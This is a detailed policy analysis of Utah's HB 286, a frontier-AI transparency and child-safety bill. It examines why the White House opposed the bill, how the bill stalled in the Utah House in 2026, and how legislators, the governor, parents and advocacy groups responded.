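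The administration may have meant what it wrote. If it objected to any state placing duties on frontier developers, then no amendment that kept the core of HB 286 would have satisfied it, and a flat refusal spared Fiefia negotiations that could not succeed. Its later actions in Tennessee partly fit this explanation. In April, Sen. Ken Yager, the Republican sponsor of a similar bill there, told a committee that he had amended it at the White House's suggestion after a phone call that morning. Axios reported him saying that the bill no longer regulated a company "simply because they are a frontier developer" and covered "only chatbots".

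A comparable cut was possible in Utah, but if Axios' source is right, the White House never proposed it. This may be because Utah already had a separate chatbot bill, Fiefia's HB 438, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act, which House leaders intended to pass. Officials willing to accept some regulation of chatbots could have let that bill go ahead and seen nothing in HB 286 worth keeping. The administration may also have become more flexible between February and April.

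Utah's Republican leaders still treated the bill as open to negotiation. On 17 February, two days after the story broke, Deseret News reported that Fiefia saw the exchange as part of a "refining process", and Schultz said the House would continue its conversations with the White House about HB 286. McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, found it "refreshing" that the White House was engaging with the legislature at all, but said they might need to "walk away" from the bill.

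## The reasons given for opposing the bill

The memo did not explain what was wrong with HB 286. Utah Republicans relayed the administration's reasons or guessed at them. Sacks had made a general case against state AI laws two months before the memo, and the White House set out its own reasoning in March, after the bill had died. Two lobbyists who write a column for Deseret News told readers that Trump had cited the bill's inconsistency with his December 2025 order, but the memo does not mention the order. Their column appears in WritingPartners' *H.B. 286 Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a web page that collects comments on the bill.

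### National security

KUER reported that McKell said the White House had expressed national security concerns, but that he did not explain them when asked. Schultz told reporters he could understand the administration's concerns when states start "telling the federal government around what to do on national security", according to Utah News Dispatch.

Taken literally, that does not describe HB 286, because the bill placed duties on companies and a state office, gave no instructions to federal agencies, and excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A better security argument is that foreign intelligence services would like to read the reports companies would have sent to Utah. Every three months, the largest developers would have sent the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy summaries of the catastrophic risks they saw in using their own models internally,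 including models the public might not yet know about. The office would also have learned of stolen model weights within 15 days. The bill did not require it to have secure systems or staff with security clearances.

The bill's safeguards on this point were weaker than they look. Companies could have redacted material to protect national security, but the Utah Legislature's text allows this only in documents a developer "publishes", and no similar clause covers reports to the office. The office could have classified a report as a protected record if the conditions in state law were met, and it "may consider" national security before passing a report to legislators or other agencies, but it did not have to do either. The clause on equivalent federal rules was also optional and would have had no effect until the federal government set a reporting standard.

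Legislators could have fixed all of this with a few lines on redaction and storage, so national security poorly explains the word "unfixable". California already required quarterly summaries of the same kind and New York was about to, so Utah's office would have held a third set. The office could also have forwarded its reports to Washington, where they might have been useful. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of recommendations to Congress dated 20 March, says national security agencies should have the technical capacity to understand frontier models, partly by consulting their developers.

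A broader argument is that anything that slows American developers helps China. Huo Jingnan, an NPR reporter, told KUER that the White House sees AI as this generation's space race. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that has supported Trump, replied that Sacks had pushed harder than anyone to loosen export controls on Nvidia's AI chips to China. "So they want it both ways", he said, adding that the chip sales were a far greater security risk than Fiefia's bill. If Sacks was behind the opposition, that is a fair point about his consistency, but it does not show that HB 286 was harmless, since a person could object to both. But nobody in the administration explained how publishing a safety plan in Utah would slow a company that already had to publish one in California.

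### The patchwork

Sacks argued against state laws in a post on X on 8 December 2025, quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that campaigns against online censorship. He wrote that developing a model in one state, training it in a second, running it in a third and delivering it over national networks is "clearly interstate commerce", which the framers meant the federal government to regulate. He added that fifty sets of rules would often contradict each other. When the order was signed three days later, he said that state legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills, a figure that Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, calls disputed. The next day he told Bloomberg TV that complying with so many regimes "will be hard for small companies and startups", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting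 California* (2025).

The concern about start-ups does not apply well to HB 286. Its planning and reporting duties were only for developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The smaller developers it covered just had to be truthful and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

The usual reply is that HB 286 mostly repeated rules the large companies already had to follow. Model Republic argued this and added that Sacks had praised New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, for moving her state's RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53, citing her as a governor who was trying to avoid a patchwork. Fiefia had also modeled his bill on SB 53, yet the White House tried to stop it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise thought that New York's law harmonized with existing rules instead of adding to the patchwork. The comparison with Hochul suggests that Sacks was inconsistent but doesn't prove it,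 because he had criticized SB 53 itself and could have been glad that New York's law was no stricter without wanting a third state to adopt similar rules.

Similar laws can still differ in ways that cost money. New York's final law and SB 53 are not identical, and the differences may matter to developers who have to comply with both, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The American Innovators Network, which speaks for start-ups, welcomed Hochul's changes in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* but complained that the law added to a "growing patchwork". HB 286 would have been a third version, with its own rule on stolen weights, its own timing for risk summaries and a new plan for protecting children. A company with $500 million in revenue could have managed that, but the cost would have been more serious if twenty more states had each added their own variations.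 Sacks's argument is much stronger against that prospect than against this one bill.

The similarity to SB 53 may have counted against HB 286. Axios noted that the two measures could set a de facto national standard just as Congress was preparing for another fight over preemption. Toscano told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that the White House seemed to want the bar for national regulation as low as possible, and that serious protections in Republican states would raise it. This is speculation about motive, though Sacks's later conduct gives it some support. In May 2026, when he was no longer the White House AI adviser, he helped persuade Trump not to sign an order setting up government testing of advanced models, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*. The order would have created a single federal testing regime, so the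 objection to a patchwork of state laws did not apply to it. But testing is a heavier burden than disclosure, so he might still have accepted a national disclosure rule.

By early March, Axios was summarizing the administration's position more simply, saying that states should hold off on AI laws in almost all cases until Congress passed a federal framework. If that was the objection to HB 286, it explains why the memo called the bill "unfixable" better than anything in the bill's text does, because Fiefia could not 
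amend the bill to change the fact that it came before a federal framework.

### Regulating development instead of use

Cullimore had raised a different concern in January, three weeks before the memo. He told Deseret News (2026) that Utah had always wanted "a super light touch on the technology and the development of AI", and that HB 286 could influence how companies build future models. He thought the bill might "conflict with the intent of the executive order", but that it could still pass if it were reworked. Senate leaders also told the newspaper that the White House had "backed away" from suing over Utah's existing approach, so changing that approach could renew the risk of a lawsuit.

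The White House took the same position in its March framework. It told Congress that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", which it described as inherently interstate and important to foreign policy and national security. This is the closest thing to an official reason for opposing a bill like HB 286, but the framework came five weeks after the memo and does not mention Utah.

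Fiefia was right that the bill dictated no design, but Cullimore's objection also rested on a fair reading of it. The bill would have covered a company because of the computing power it used in training, regardless of how its products affected people in Utah, and the state could have fined the company for skipping an internal risk review it had promised to carry out. Someone who wanted the state to stay out of AI laboratories altogether had reason to vote no.

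The objection is much weaker against the child protection plan, which concerned chatbots that minors were likely to use. The plan was meant to protect consumers from a product on the market, which Cullimore said Utah should be doing. The March framework also objects to states penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, but HB 286 would have penalized companies only for breaking their own duties under the act.

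### Scope and innovation

Sen. Dan McCay, the Republican whom Fiefia was challenging in a primary, told AP in April that the bill's failure was a good thing. He noted that it went beyond child safety to protect whistleblowers and make companies disclose risks to the public. "It would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business," he said.

McCay was right about the scope. Much of HB 286 deals with catastrophic risks, and supporters who presented it simply as a child safety bill were describing the part that was easiest to defend. His prediction about innovation is weaker. The bill's definition of a frontier developer does not depend on where a company is based, so a company that moved an office out of Utah would still have had the same duties. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all based in California, which already had most of the same rules. Utah's smaller companies would have kept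 the regulatory sandbox, which KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* describes as the friendlier half of a two-track approach.

The lack of any link to Utah raises a legal problem that McCay did not mention. The December 2025 order objects to state laws that regulate beyond state borders, and the Justice Department could have raised the same objection to a Utah law governing how a California company reviews its internal use of a model.

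The Libertas Institute, a free-market think tank in Utah, had made the innovation argument more fully before the memo arrived. In a statement posted on the WritingPartners page on 10 February, it predicted that companies would delay useful updates, filter out anything controversial, or decide that Utah was not worth the risk. It blamed large penalties and vague terms, including "severe emotional distress". The bill does not define that phrase, although the duty to report child safety incidents depends on it. A company with millions of users would have had to decide which upsetting conversations to report, and might have found it safer to restrict what teenagers could do. A clearer definition would have fixed much of this defect. Libertas also objected that companies would have to keep publishing summaries as their models changed. The bill gave them more room than the statement suggests, because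 each company's plan would have explained how it decided that a model had changed enough to require a new summary.

Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, another Utah think tank, told Deseret News that Fiefia's AI bills could raise First Amendment problems by controlling what information people get from AI programs. That criticism applies more to Fiefia's chatbot bill, HB 438, than to HB 286, which banned no content. Libertas's complaint that HB 286 "compels public narratives about internal risk judgments" fits the bill better. The administration could have based a similar objection to the bill on the order's passage about disclosure laws and the First Amendment, but it never did so publicly.

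### The child safety assurances

Sacks had told Republicans that the administration would leave child safety laws alone. In his December post on X, he acknowledged that states could still regulate child safety, and at the signing ceremony he said, "kids safety, we're going to protect, we're not pushing back on that". Hendrix found that the draft order circulated in November had no exception for child safety, so the administration had added it during the argument over the order.

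After the memo, critics accused the White House of going back on its word. An opinion article from the Institute for Family Studies in Deseret News (2026) described the exception as a compromise with Trump voters who disliked the order, and said the White House had "abruptly reneged" on it by targeting HB 286. In MacKenzie's press release, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation dismissed the talk of protecting children as "lip service". The Republican state lawmakers who wrote to Trump in March also cited the order's exception, Mintz noted.

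In Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill*, a White House official said that the administration "has never told a State that it cannot enact child safety protections". The official did not say whether HB 286 counted as a child safety measure.

The order's child safety exception limits only what the administration may ask Congress to preempt, and the bill combined child protection with rules on catastrophic risk, so both sides could cite the order. Some child safety advocates had warned about the exception's limits well before the memo. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation told supporters in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI* that the claim of a general exemption was "not the full truth". Sacks seemed to be deliberately misleading Republican governors about the exemption, according to an article carried by the National Education Policy Center. Mintz also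 reads the order as not exempting every state AI law that invokes child safety.

The charge of broken promises is therefore weak if based on the order, but Sacks's statement supports it much more strongly because he did not limit his assurance to recommendations for Congress. A Republican legislator who heard "we're not pushing back on that" could reasonably have expected the White House to object to HB 286's catastrophic risk rules but leave its child protection plan alone. The memo instead opposed the whole bill. Even some of Trump's allies would have found the bill acceptable. *An America First Federal AI Framework*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the president, urged Congress to distinguish protections "such as child safety and transparency" from ideological mandates like Colorado's.

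### Whether a child-only bill would have been acceptable

Fiefia could have cut HB 286 down to the child protection plan, with its risk summaries and incident reports. The White House might have tolerated that version. The best evidence is the Tennessee bill, which Yager narrowed to cover only chatbots at the White House's suggestion. Axios reported in April that Nebraska legislators also narrowed a Republican transparency bill after White House officials pushed for changes. In Utah, Schultz said the House would "for sure" go ahead with HB 438, even though he sympathized with the objections to HB 286. HB 438 passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate. KSL, which blamed the White House for the failure of HB 286, did not blame it for that vote.

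Removing the catastrophic risk rules might not have been enough to end the White House's opposition. Yager's amended bill no longer singled out frontier developers, but the child protection plan in HB 286 applied only to large frontier developers, so Fiefia would probably have had to rewrite it to cover chatbot operators in general. A child safety purpose also seems not to have protected a bill in Florida. Gov. DeSantis's proposal included parental controls for minors using AI, and Model Republic reported that White House officials had contacted legislators about opposing it. The proposal covered other subjects too, so the officials may have objected to those instead.

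By March the administration was offering states less than the order's exception had seemed to promise. In the framework, the White House asked Congress to let states enforce their own "generally applicable" laws protecting children, and gave bans on child sexual abuse material as the example. A generally applicable law covers everyone, whatever technology they use, and a duty to write a child protection plan for AI chatbots does not fit that description. But another passage in the framework would also spare "particular laws to protect children", so it is unclear whether such a duty would survive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* called this the right balance, since the framework also asks Congress for national age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use. A version of HB 286 that covered only child protection might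 have avoided a memo in February and still lost its force under the federal law the White House wanted Congress to pass.

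## Did the memo kill the bill? The legislative record

The House circled HB 286, putting it on hold, on 5 February. The memo from the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs is dated 12 February, so it cannot have caused the first delay, though it may have made the delay permanent. The private conversations with Fiefia probably began early enough to have contributed to the first delay.

### The bill's progress

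| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 January | The House introduces the bill |
| 27 January | A House committee recommends the first substitute, 8 to 0, with two members absent |
| 5 February | The bill comes up on the House floor, and the House circles it |
| 12 February | The White House issues its memo |
| 3 March | The House sends the bill back to the Rules Committee |
| 6 March | The House strikes the enacting clause and files the bill with those that did not pass |

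The committee vote appears in the Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) and in the committee's report to the speaker, published by the Utah House of Representatives. The other legislative dates come from PRIA, a bill-tracking service. Trackers run by the advocacy group Better Utah and by BillTrack50 agree with it.

The trackers are easy to misread. Better Utah labels the 5 February step "House Floor Vote", but the House did not vote on passage that day. PRIA lists 16 votes for the bill and none against, but that total counts the same eight committee members twice, once when they adopted the substitute and again when they recommended it.

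Fiefia sat on the committee and was one of the eight. Two members, Colin Jack and Verona Mauga, did not vote. Jack voted on the next bill that afternoon, so he may have stepped out or preferred not to take a side. Seven members of the public spoke for HB 286, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt helped Fiefia present it. Two people spoke against it, one from TechNet and one from the Abundance Institute, so organized opposition was on record 16 days before the memo.

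### Errors about where and when it died

Every step in the bill's history took place in the House, yet some news reports say it died in the Senate. The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI. States and Congress keep saying no* (2026) made the mistake in April, and Broadband Breakfast repeated it in late November. AP wrote that the administration had sent its letter "to the Senate" and that the measure "quickly died". It did not say in which chamber, but most readers would conclude that senators killed the bill. The confusion probably arose because Cullimore, the memo's best-known recipient, leads the Senate majority.

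The Next Web, which placed the bill's failure in the wrong chamber, also wrote that Sen. Dan McCay, Fiefia's primary opponent, "helped kill the bill". The bill died in the House, so McCay, as a senator, never had a vote on it. He could have lobbied House members in private, but the article gives no evidence that he did, and AP reported only that he was glad the bill had failed.

Other reports get the order of events wrong. UPR wrote that the memo came "just days" before the House circled the bill, but it came a week after. According to AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), progress stalled after the memo. KSL wrote that the bill stalled in the last days of the session, but the House had stopped work on it a month before the session ended. (KSL also reported at first that HB 286 had passed, and later corrected the article.) All three accounts make the memo look more decisive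 than the dates allow. KUER correctly reported in February that the bill had been stuck since the start of the month, but the same article suggested that the memo had "worked".

### Why the House circled the bill

The bill came up on the floor only once, so the debate UPR describes must have taken place on 5 February. Fiefia told the House about Adam Raine, as he had told the committee. Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader, then moved to circle the bill. UPR does not give Snider's reason, and the legislative record has no roll call for the motion.

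Circling a bill is often routine. In the same week, the House circled a fire code bill at its sponsor's request, according to the *House Floor Time Report* from UASD, an association of Utah's special districts. Snider, a party leader, made the motion to circle HB 286. The leadership may have wanted to stop the bill, or Snider may have been managing the calendar, perhaps with Fiefia's agreement.

Cost is one possible reason, though the bill's estimated cost had just fallen. Citizen Portal, which publishes machine-written summaries of public meetings, describes the House holding back other bills because of their fiscal notes, the official cost estimates. Analysts completed the note for the substitute version of HB 286 on 4 February, the day before the House circled it. The net cost to the state's main funds, counting start-up and one year of operation, fell from $262,800 in the Utah Legislature's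 first note to $159,800 in the second, partly because penalties would have paid for the attorney general's lawsuits. Lawmakers who wanted the bill could have found that sum in the month they had left.

Snider might also have wanted to give Fiefia time to negotiate an amendment. If so, nothing from the negotiations reached the record, and the substitute of 27 January was still the current text when the bill died. That is consistent with the claim by Axios' source that the White House offered no changes. It is equally consistent with Fiefia lacking the votes, since he needed 38 and had received only eight in committee.

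By then, the bill faced resistance within Utah's Republican leadership. Senate Majority Leader Cullimore had voiced his doubts in Deseret News' *Deadly AI relationships with children?* (2026), published as the session opened. House members had little reason to spend floor time on a bill that he disliked in its current form. Industry had not been persuaded either. Fiefia told the newspaper that he was working with "all of tech and AI companies" to find a consensus, and in March he was still promising KSL that he would refine the approach with industry before the next session.

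White House pressure is the remaining possible cause of the delay. The calls that Axios reported may have begun around 1 February, about four days before the House circled the bill, and Fiefia's own account allows for an earlier start. The calls could therefore have caused the delay, but no account describes an official speaking to Snider or Schultz before 5 February, or Fiefia asking for a pause because of what he had heard.

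Cost looks like the weakest of these explanations. Republican leaders' doubts and the calls from Washington are both plausible. They could also have reinforced each other, because a White House official who called Utah in early February would have found the Senate majority leader already skeptical.

### What happened after the memo

The House held the bill for 26 days, from 5 February to 3 March, and 19 of those days came after the memo. The memo could only have affected whether anyone brought the bill back during those 19 days, and nobody did. On 26 February Utah News Dispatch reported that the bill was still on hold and could stay there for the rest of the session.

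The last entries in the bill's history give little evidence of motive. On 3 March, the deadline for the House to consider its own members' bills, it sent HB 286 back to the Rules Committee. On 6 March, the last day of the session, the House was clearing its files. It struck the enacting clause from HB 286 and from another of Fiefia's bills, which the Senate had already voted down.

Melissa McKay, a Utah advocate, gave the most direct account of the memo's effect when she told Axios that confusion over it had doomed the bill. She had followed the bill closely and testified for it in committee, but as a supporter she also had reason to blame an outside opponent more than a lack of votes. Her account does not explain why the House had circled the bill a week earlier, and she did not name a legislator who changed sides. It is most believable as a description of late February, when members who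 might have agreed to take the bill up again had a new reason not to.

Speaker Mike Schultz told reporters that the House would keep studying HB 286, Utah News Dispatch reported. With about two weeks of the 45-day session left, further study meant that the bill would probably lapse. Schultz did not say that the White House was the reason, but he spoke sympathetically of the administration's concerns when he discussed the bill. In the report, he does not mention cost, a shortage of votes or the industry's complaints. This is the best evidence that the memo mattered to the people who controlled the calendar, though he may have talked about the White House only because reporters asked.

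Fiefia blamed Washington more openly as time went on. In February he described the memo as the start of a dialogue. In a statement to KSL after the session, he blamed nobody and said the bill was "meant to start an important conversation". In an interview for Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026), published on 11 March, he said that "silencing states is not the answer". Later in March he told NPR that the bill never got a vote because the administration had intervened with its one-line memo. His view carries weight because he knew what House leaders had said to him. Yet by his own account the memo was one part of a longer effort, and he did not explain what had happened on 5 February.

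Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Bloomberg Government that many legislators in Republican states believe in AI bills, but the bills fail because a governor or speaker who occupies a "choke point" gets intimidated. Utah's procedure partly fits this description. One leader's motion took the bill off the floor, and the other 74 members never had to record a position. The procedure does not show whether Snider or Schultz felt intimidated. Carson was speaking mainly about Florida, where the House speaker had said publicly that he preferred to leave AI to the federal government.

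### The companion chatbot bill

Fiefia's other AI bill that session, HB 438, gives some idea of how HB 286 might have fared without a White House memo. HB 438 dealt with chatbots designed to act as friends or romantic partners. It started in the same chamber as HB 286, and no one has reported a White House memo against it.

The House committee approved HB 438 by 8 votes to 1 on 12 February, the date of the memo, according to PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). The full House passed it 68 to 1 on 20 February, five days after Axios revealed the memo. A letter from the Utah House shows that the clerk sent the bill to the Senate the same day. House Republicans were therefore willing to back an AI bill from a sponsor whom the White House had just opposed.

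Legislators were willing to pass other AI bills too. On the same day, 20 February, the House voted 66 to 0 for HB 276, as PRIA records, and the Senate later passed an amended version 23 to 3. The governor signed it on 24 March, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026), so Bloomberg Government was wrong to report that Utah's session had ended without passing any of its AI bills. HB 276 also shows that a circled bill can still pass quickly. The Senate circled it twice on 4 March, lifted the circle both times, and passed it the same day.

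A general fear of angering the White House over AI cannot explain these votes. If fear affected what happened to HB 286, it was fear about that bill in particular, as one would expect after a memo that singled it out.

The comparison is still only suggestive, because the memo was not the only difference between the two cases. HB 438, the chatbot bill, regulated how companies offer a product to consumers, while HB 286 covered how they assess and manage their most powerful models. HB 438 grew out of recommendations from the state's own AI policy office, and minutes from the Utah Legislature show that the office's director, Zach Boyd, helped present it. Its fines were far smaller, at up to $2,500 per violation in the final version, according to Better Utah, compared with $1 million or more under HB 286. The bills also had different Senate backers. Cullimore sponsored HB 438, and McKell had agreed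 to carry HB 286.

In the January interview with Deseret News, Cullimore questioned HB 286 but said the Senate would probably support the chatbot bill because it protected consumers. He said this before the conversations that Axios dated to early February, so at least some of the difference in the bills' reception would have existed whatever the White House did.

HB 438, the chatbot bill, may also have made it easier to drop HB 286, because it let House members vote to protect children from AI without opposing the president. Schultz promised to move HB 438 in the same remarks in which he put HB 286 off for study. The lack of a known memo about HB 438 does not prove that the White House stayed silent on it, since its calls about HB 286 became public only because someone told a reporter.

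HB 438 then failed in the Senate. Senators postponed it on 4 March and took it up again the next day, when three new substitutes appeared. The last, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), carries Cullimore's name and a time stamp of 7:35 p.m. The bill was weaker by then. The version Fiefia described to the House would have required hourly reminders to minors that they were not talking to a person, Utah News Dispatch reported, and the final text required them every three hours. It still got only 12 of the 15 votes it needed, with 15 against and two members absent. Opponents warned that the definition of a companion chatbot could include tools for education and mental health, according to Citizen Portal's *Votes at a glance* (2026), another machine-written summary.

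### How much difference the White House made

The Senate vote suggests that HB 286 could easily have died there even if the White House had not intervened. Senators rejected a milder bill that their majority leader, Cullimore, had sponsored and amended, and that the House had passed almost unanimously. HB 286 would have reached them with larger penalties, opposition from the technology industry and doubts from Cullimore. A rewrite that satisfied him might have improved its chances, but he had not said what wording he would accept.

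The evidence that the White House hurt the bill is stronger in the House. The bill had cleared committee without a dissenting vote, and the House later passed Fiefia's other AI bill with only one member opposed. In January, Cullimore thought HB 286 could be fixed. After the memo, the speaker explained why he understood the administration's objections, and the bill's Senate sponsor talked about abandoning it. The memo probably helped turn a delay in the House into a defeat, and the earlier calls may have contributed to the delay.

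Whether the House would otherwise have passed the bill depends on why Snider moved to circle it on 5 February. If he did so because of the calls, the White House had stopped the bill before it wrote the memo. If the reason was that Fiefia was short of votes, the bill was already difficult to pass and the memo made it harder.

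## How the memo was received: officials, advocates and polls

Few elected officials in Utah criticized the memo in public. Fiefia answered it politely while his bill was still pending, and Gov. Spencer Cox defended the state's right to regulate AI without addressing HB 286. Most of the open anger came from bereaved parents, child safety groups and conservative writers, who pointed to polls showing that Utah voters wanted rules for AI companies.

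### Fiefia's responses

In January, three weeks before the memo, Fiefia told Deseret News that he shared the goal of American leadership in AI and wanted "to work with the administration and not fight it." In his first statement after the memo leaked, he thanked the White House for its engagement and told Axios he hoped for common ground that would let AI flourish while protecting children. Two days later he told Deseret News that he appreciated hearing the administration's "strong concerns" so plainly, but that legislators would treat the White House as one stakeholder among many. When KUER asked whether he agreed that the bill was "unfixable", he replied that AI regulation would continue in Utah and around the country, and he described the memo as the start of a "future partnership".

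He became blunter once the session had ended. On 11 March he told Bloomberg Government that he understood the desire for a federal standard and supported one, but his job was to protect his constituents. He expected to return to the subject in 2027, perhaps with a stronger bill. Later that month he told NPR that Congress was so gridlocked that "they not only will not act, they can't act". By April he was telling Republican activists that states' rights mattered most when a fellow Republican held power, because people could see only then that the principle was sincere. According to AP, he said he agreed with much of what Trump said on taxes, but "I disagree with him on this".

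His tone had changed more than his position. He had called the December 2025 order an overreach before the memo, and he still wanted Congress to write a national standard after the bill died.

### Governor Cox

At a Politico event for governors in Washington on 19 February, Cox called it "preposterous" for the administration to tell states what to do about AI and gambling (Deseret News, 2026). Route Fifty's *Republican governor asserts states' right to legislate AI* (2026), the fullest account of his remarks on AI, also reported that he supported Trump's general push to unleash American AI and wanted companies to build data centers as long as they paid for them. Cox said it was one thing for a company to develop a model in competition with China, but "once you start selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state", he would get involved, and he expected the Supreme Court to back him.

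Model Republic took these remarks as a sign that Utah's own governor was resisting the campaign against HB 286. The remarks only partly support that reading. As an example of what a state should stop, Cox gave a chatbot sold to children, which was the subject of Fiefia's other bill, HB 438. He suggested that a state might leave a company alone while it developed its model, but much of HB 286 dealt with model development. According to Deseret News, he had said in a December 2025 speech that he opposed heavy-handed regulation of AI development. The child protection plan in HB 286 fitted his concerns well, but the rest of the bill did not clearly fit them.

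None of the reports on the event quotes Cox endorsing HB 286. Accounts of the bill's last two weeks don't mention him asking House leaders for a vote, although parents wrote to him in late February urging him to help. Cox had no power to bring the bill to the floor, but he could have said he would sign it, which would have made it somewhat easier for nervous Republicans to support.

Two of Cox's officials spoke at a panel on AI and children on 3 March (Deseret News, 2026). Margaret Busse, who runs the Department of Commerce, said the state should regulate how companies deploy AI but not how they develop the underlying technology. Her department oversees the office that would have received companies' incident reports under HB 286. Aimee Winder Newton, director of the Utah Office of Families, sounded closer to Fiefia, saying she did not trust technology companies to come to the table "unless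 they're forced to". Busse's view, which Senate Majority Leader Cullimore shared, may explain Cox's silence on the bill better than fear of Trump does. The day before the panel, Speaker Schultz had told Deseret News that HB 286 would probably not get a vote because it "went well beyond protecting kids".

### The Republican legislators' letter to Trump

Also on 3 March, 51 Republican state legislators from 22 states sent a letter to Trump. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had attacked the memo in February, announced the letter in a press release by Rocco, *50+ GOP Lawmakers Urge Trump to Allow States to Lead*. The group also organized appeals from state legislators to Congress in June 2025 and June 2026, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*. Its president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic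 congressman, which may be why the group left the argument to Republicans in this case.

The signers declared strong support for Trump's commitment to American leadership in AI and thanked the White House for its AI Action Plan. They blamed unnamed "officials" for pressing legislators in Utah and elsewhere to abandon bills, which gave Trump a way to change course without admitting the policy had been his. They acknowledged that inconsistent state rules were a fair concern and offered to help make them consistent. But they thought the recent interventions went beyond coordination and aimed to prevent states from holding the technology industry to account. They asked the White House to stop trying to block state AI laws, including those from Republican legislatures, and to work with states as partners.

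The signers based much of their case on federalism. They argued that states can try out policies that Congress may later adopt, and that freezing that work would "risk infringing on states' rights", as Mintz quoted them. They did not mention the December 2025 order or its child safety exception, although Mintz described the letter as pointing to that exception. They cited an earlier order, from January 2025, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. They also did not refer to HB 286 by number or ask Trump to withdraw the memo.

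Two Utah legislators, Rep. Paul Cutler and Sen. Heidi Balderree, signed the letter to Trump. Cutler was one of the Utah Republicans who had objected to Trump's order in December, KSL reported. Fiefia and McKell, the sponsors of HB 286, did not sign, and neither did any of the legislature's leaders. In 2025 dozens of Utah legislators, including Schultz, had signed Fiefia's letter against a federal moratorium. That letter went to Utah's own senators about a bill in Congress, so it was easier to sign than a complaint to the president from an out-of-state group. Even so, Utah's two signatures seem few compared with Ohio's 13, given that the letter to Trump was partly about Utah.

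The letter came too late to save HB 286, which the House sent back to the Rules Committee on the day the signers delivered it. It is more useful as a measure of Republican opinion, though some legislators with similar views were not among its 51 signers, including Republican state senators Tracy Pennycuick of Pennsylvania and Angela Paxton of Texas. Pennycuick, who had sponsored a chatbot bill, told NPR that she was only "mildly interested" in what the federal government was doing because it took too long. Paxton agreed with the White House that a patchwork of state laws was undesirable but wanted states to keep their power to legislate until Congress had passed a strong law.

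### Parents, child safety groups and billboards

In late February the parents' group ParentsRISE! wrote to Cox, Schultz, Cullimore and Senate President Stuart Adams, asking them to revive HB 286 and "stand up to David Sacks". The parents wrote that officials in Washington who would not discuss the bill on its merits had "not earned the authority to kill it". Mitchell (2026), in *'Social Media Murdered My Son'*, counted ten parents behind the letter, while Deseret News counted nine.

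Jennie DeSerio, who led the effort, grew up in Ogden, Utah. Her 16-year-old son Mason died by suicide in Arkansas in 2022, after TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about suicide over 13 days. Other parents who signed had lost children to fentanyl bought online, cyberbullying or sextortion. HB 286 would not have covered most of these cases, because its child protection rules applied to chatbots and not social media feeds. The parents wrote that social media companies had never had to disclose what they knew about the risks to children, and that AI companies were now trying to win the same freedom. This comparison supports a duty to disclose, but it doesn't show how often chatbots harm children.

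A White House spokesperson told Mitchell that Trump had called for a national framework that protects children and that the administration was having "productive conversations with state and local leaders", but did not address the bill. Mitchell also reported that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Michael Kratsios heads, had taken no official position against HB 286. The memo from the Office of Intergovernmental Affairs remained the administration's only formal statement on the bill.

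About a dozen child safety groups sent Utah's legislative leaders a separate letter, Axios reported. Melissa McKay's Child First Policy Center led the effort. The groups appealed to party loyalty, writing that "nothing in the bill runs counter to the priorities of the Republican Party" and that Trump's supporters in Utah wanted the bill. They also published an opinion article in the Deseret News. The Utah PTA, the state's parent-teacher association, listed HB 286 among the bills it supported.

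McKay's group then paid "a few thousand dollars", by her account, to run digital billboards at four places in downtown Salt Lake City for a week. In one design, the group told Sacks to "stay away from our AI transparency bills", and in the other it claimed that 90% of Utahns supported AI transparency and child safety legislation. The billboards probably reached more people through news coverage than from the street.

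The campaigners used similar language. McKay called Sacks an "unelected Silicon Valley adviser", the parents complained of "unelected officials in D.C.", and mass text messages to Utah voters blamed "an unelected White House bureaucrat". The groups may have shared talking points. Blaming Sacks, like the legislators' complaint about "officials", let Republicans oppose the policy without opposing Trump.

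### Opinion writers

Conservative writers were prominent among the memo's critics. The Institute for Family Studies article in Deseret News addressed Republican legislators who were reluctant to defy their president. The writers granted that loyalty is a virtue, but said it "should go both ways" and that legislators owed more to the Constitution, their families and their voters than to their party. The magazine Compact ran a piece that made much the same argument in similar words. Sacks had claimed that the order was needed against "woke" laws in Democratic states, which the piece called a "canard" because the first major target was a Republican bill in Utah.

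Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute argued in the Washington Examiner that multinational companies often follow the strictest rules they face anywhere, so Americans may end up living under European or Chinese rules if they write none of their own. This is a reasonable argument for American standards in general, but a weaker one for HB 286, which set no standards for what a model could say or do and would have left companies just as bound by European law as before. His article appeared on 4 March, when the bill was already back in the Rules Committee.

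A former member of Congress who had spent nearly a decade on the House Intelligence Committee answered the national security objection in Deseret News (2026) without mentioning the memo. The writer argued that other countries adopt American technology partly because they trust it, so requiring companies to be open about risks would strengthen the United States against China. This addresses the concern that McKell had relayed from the White House, but not the narrower worry about sensitive reports being held in a state office.

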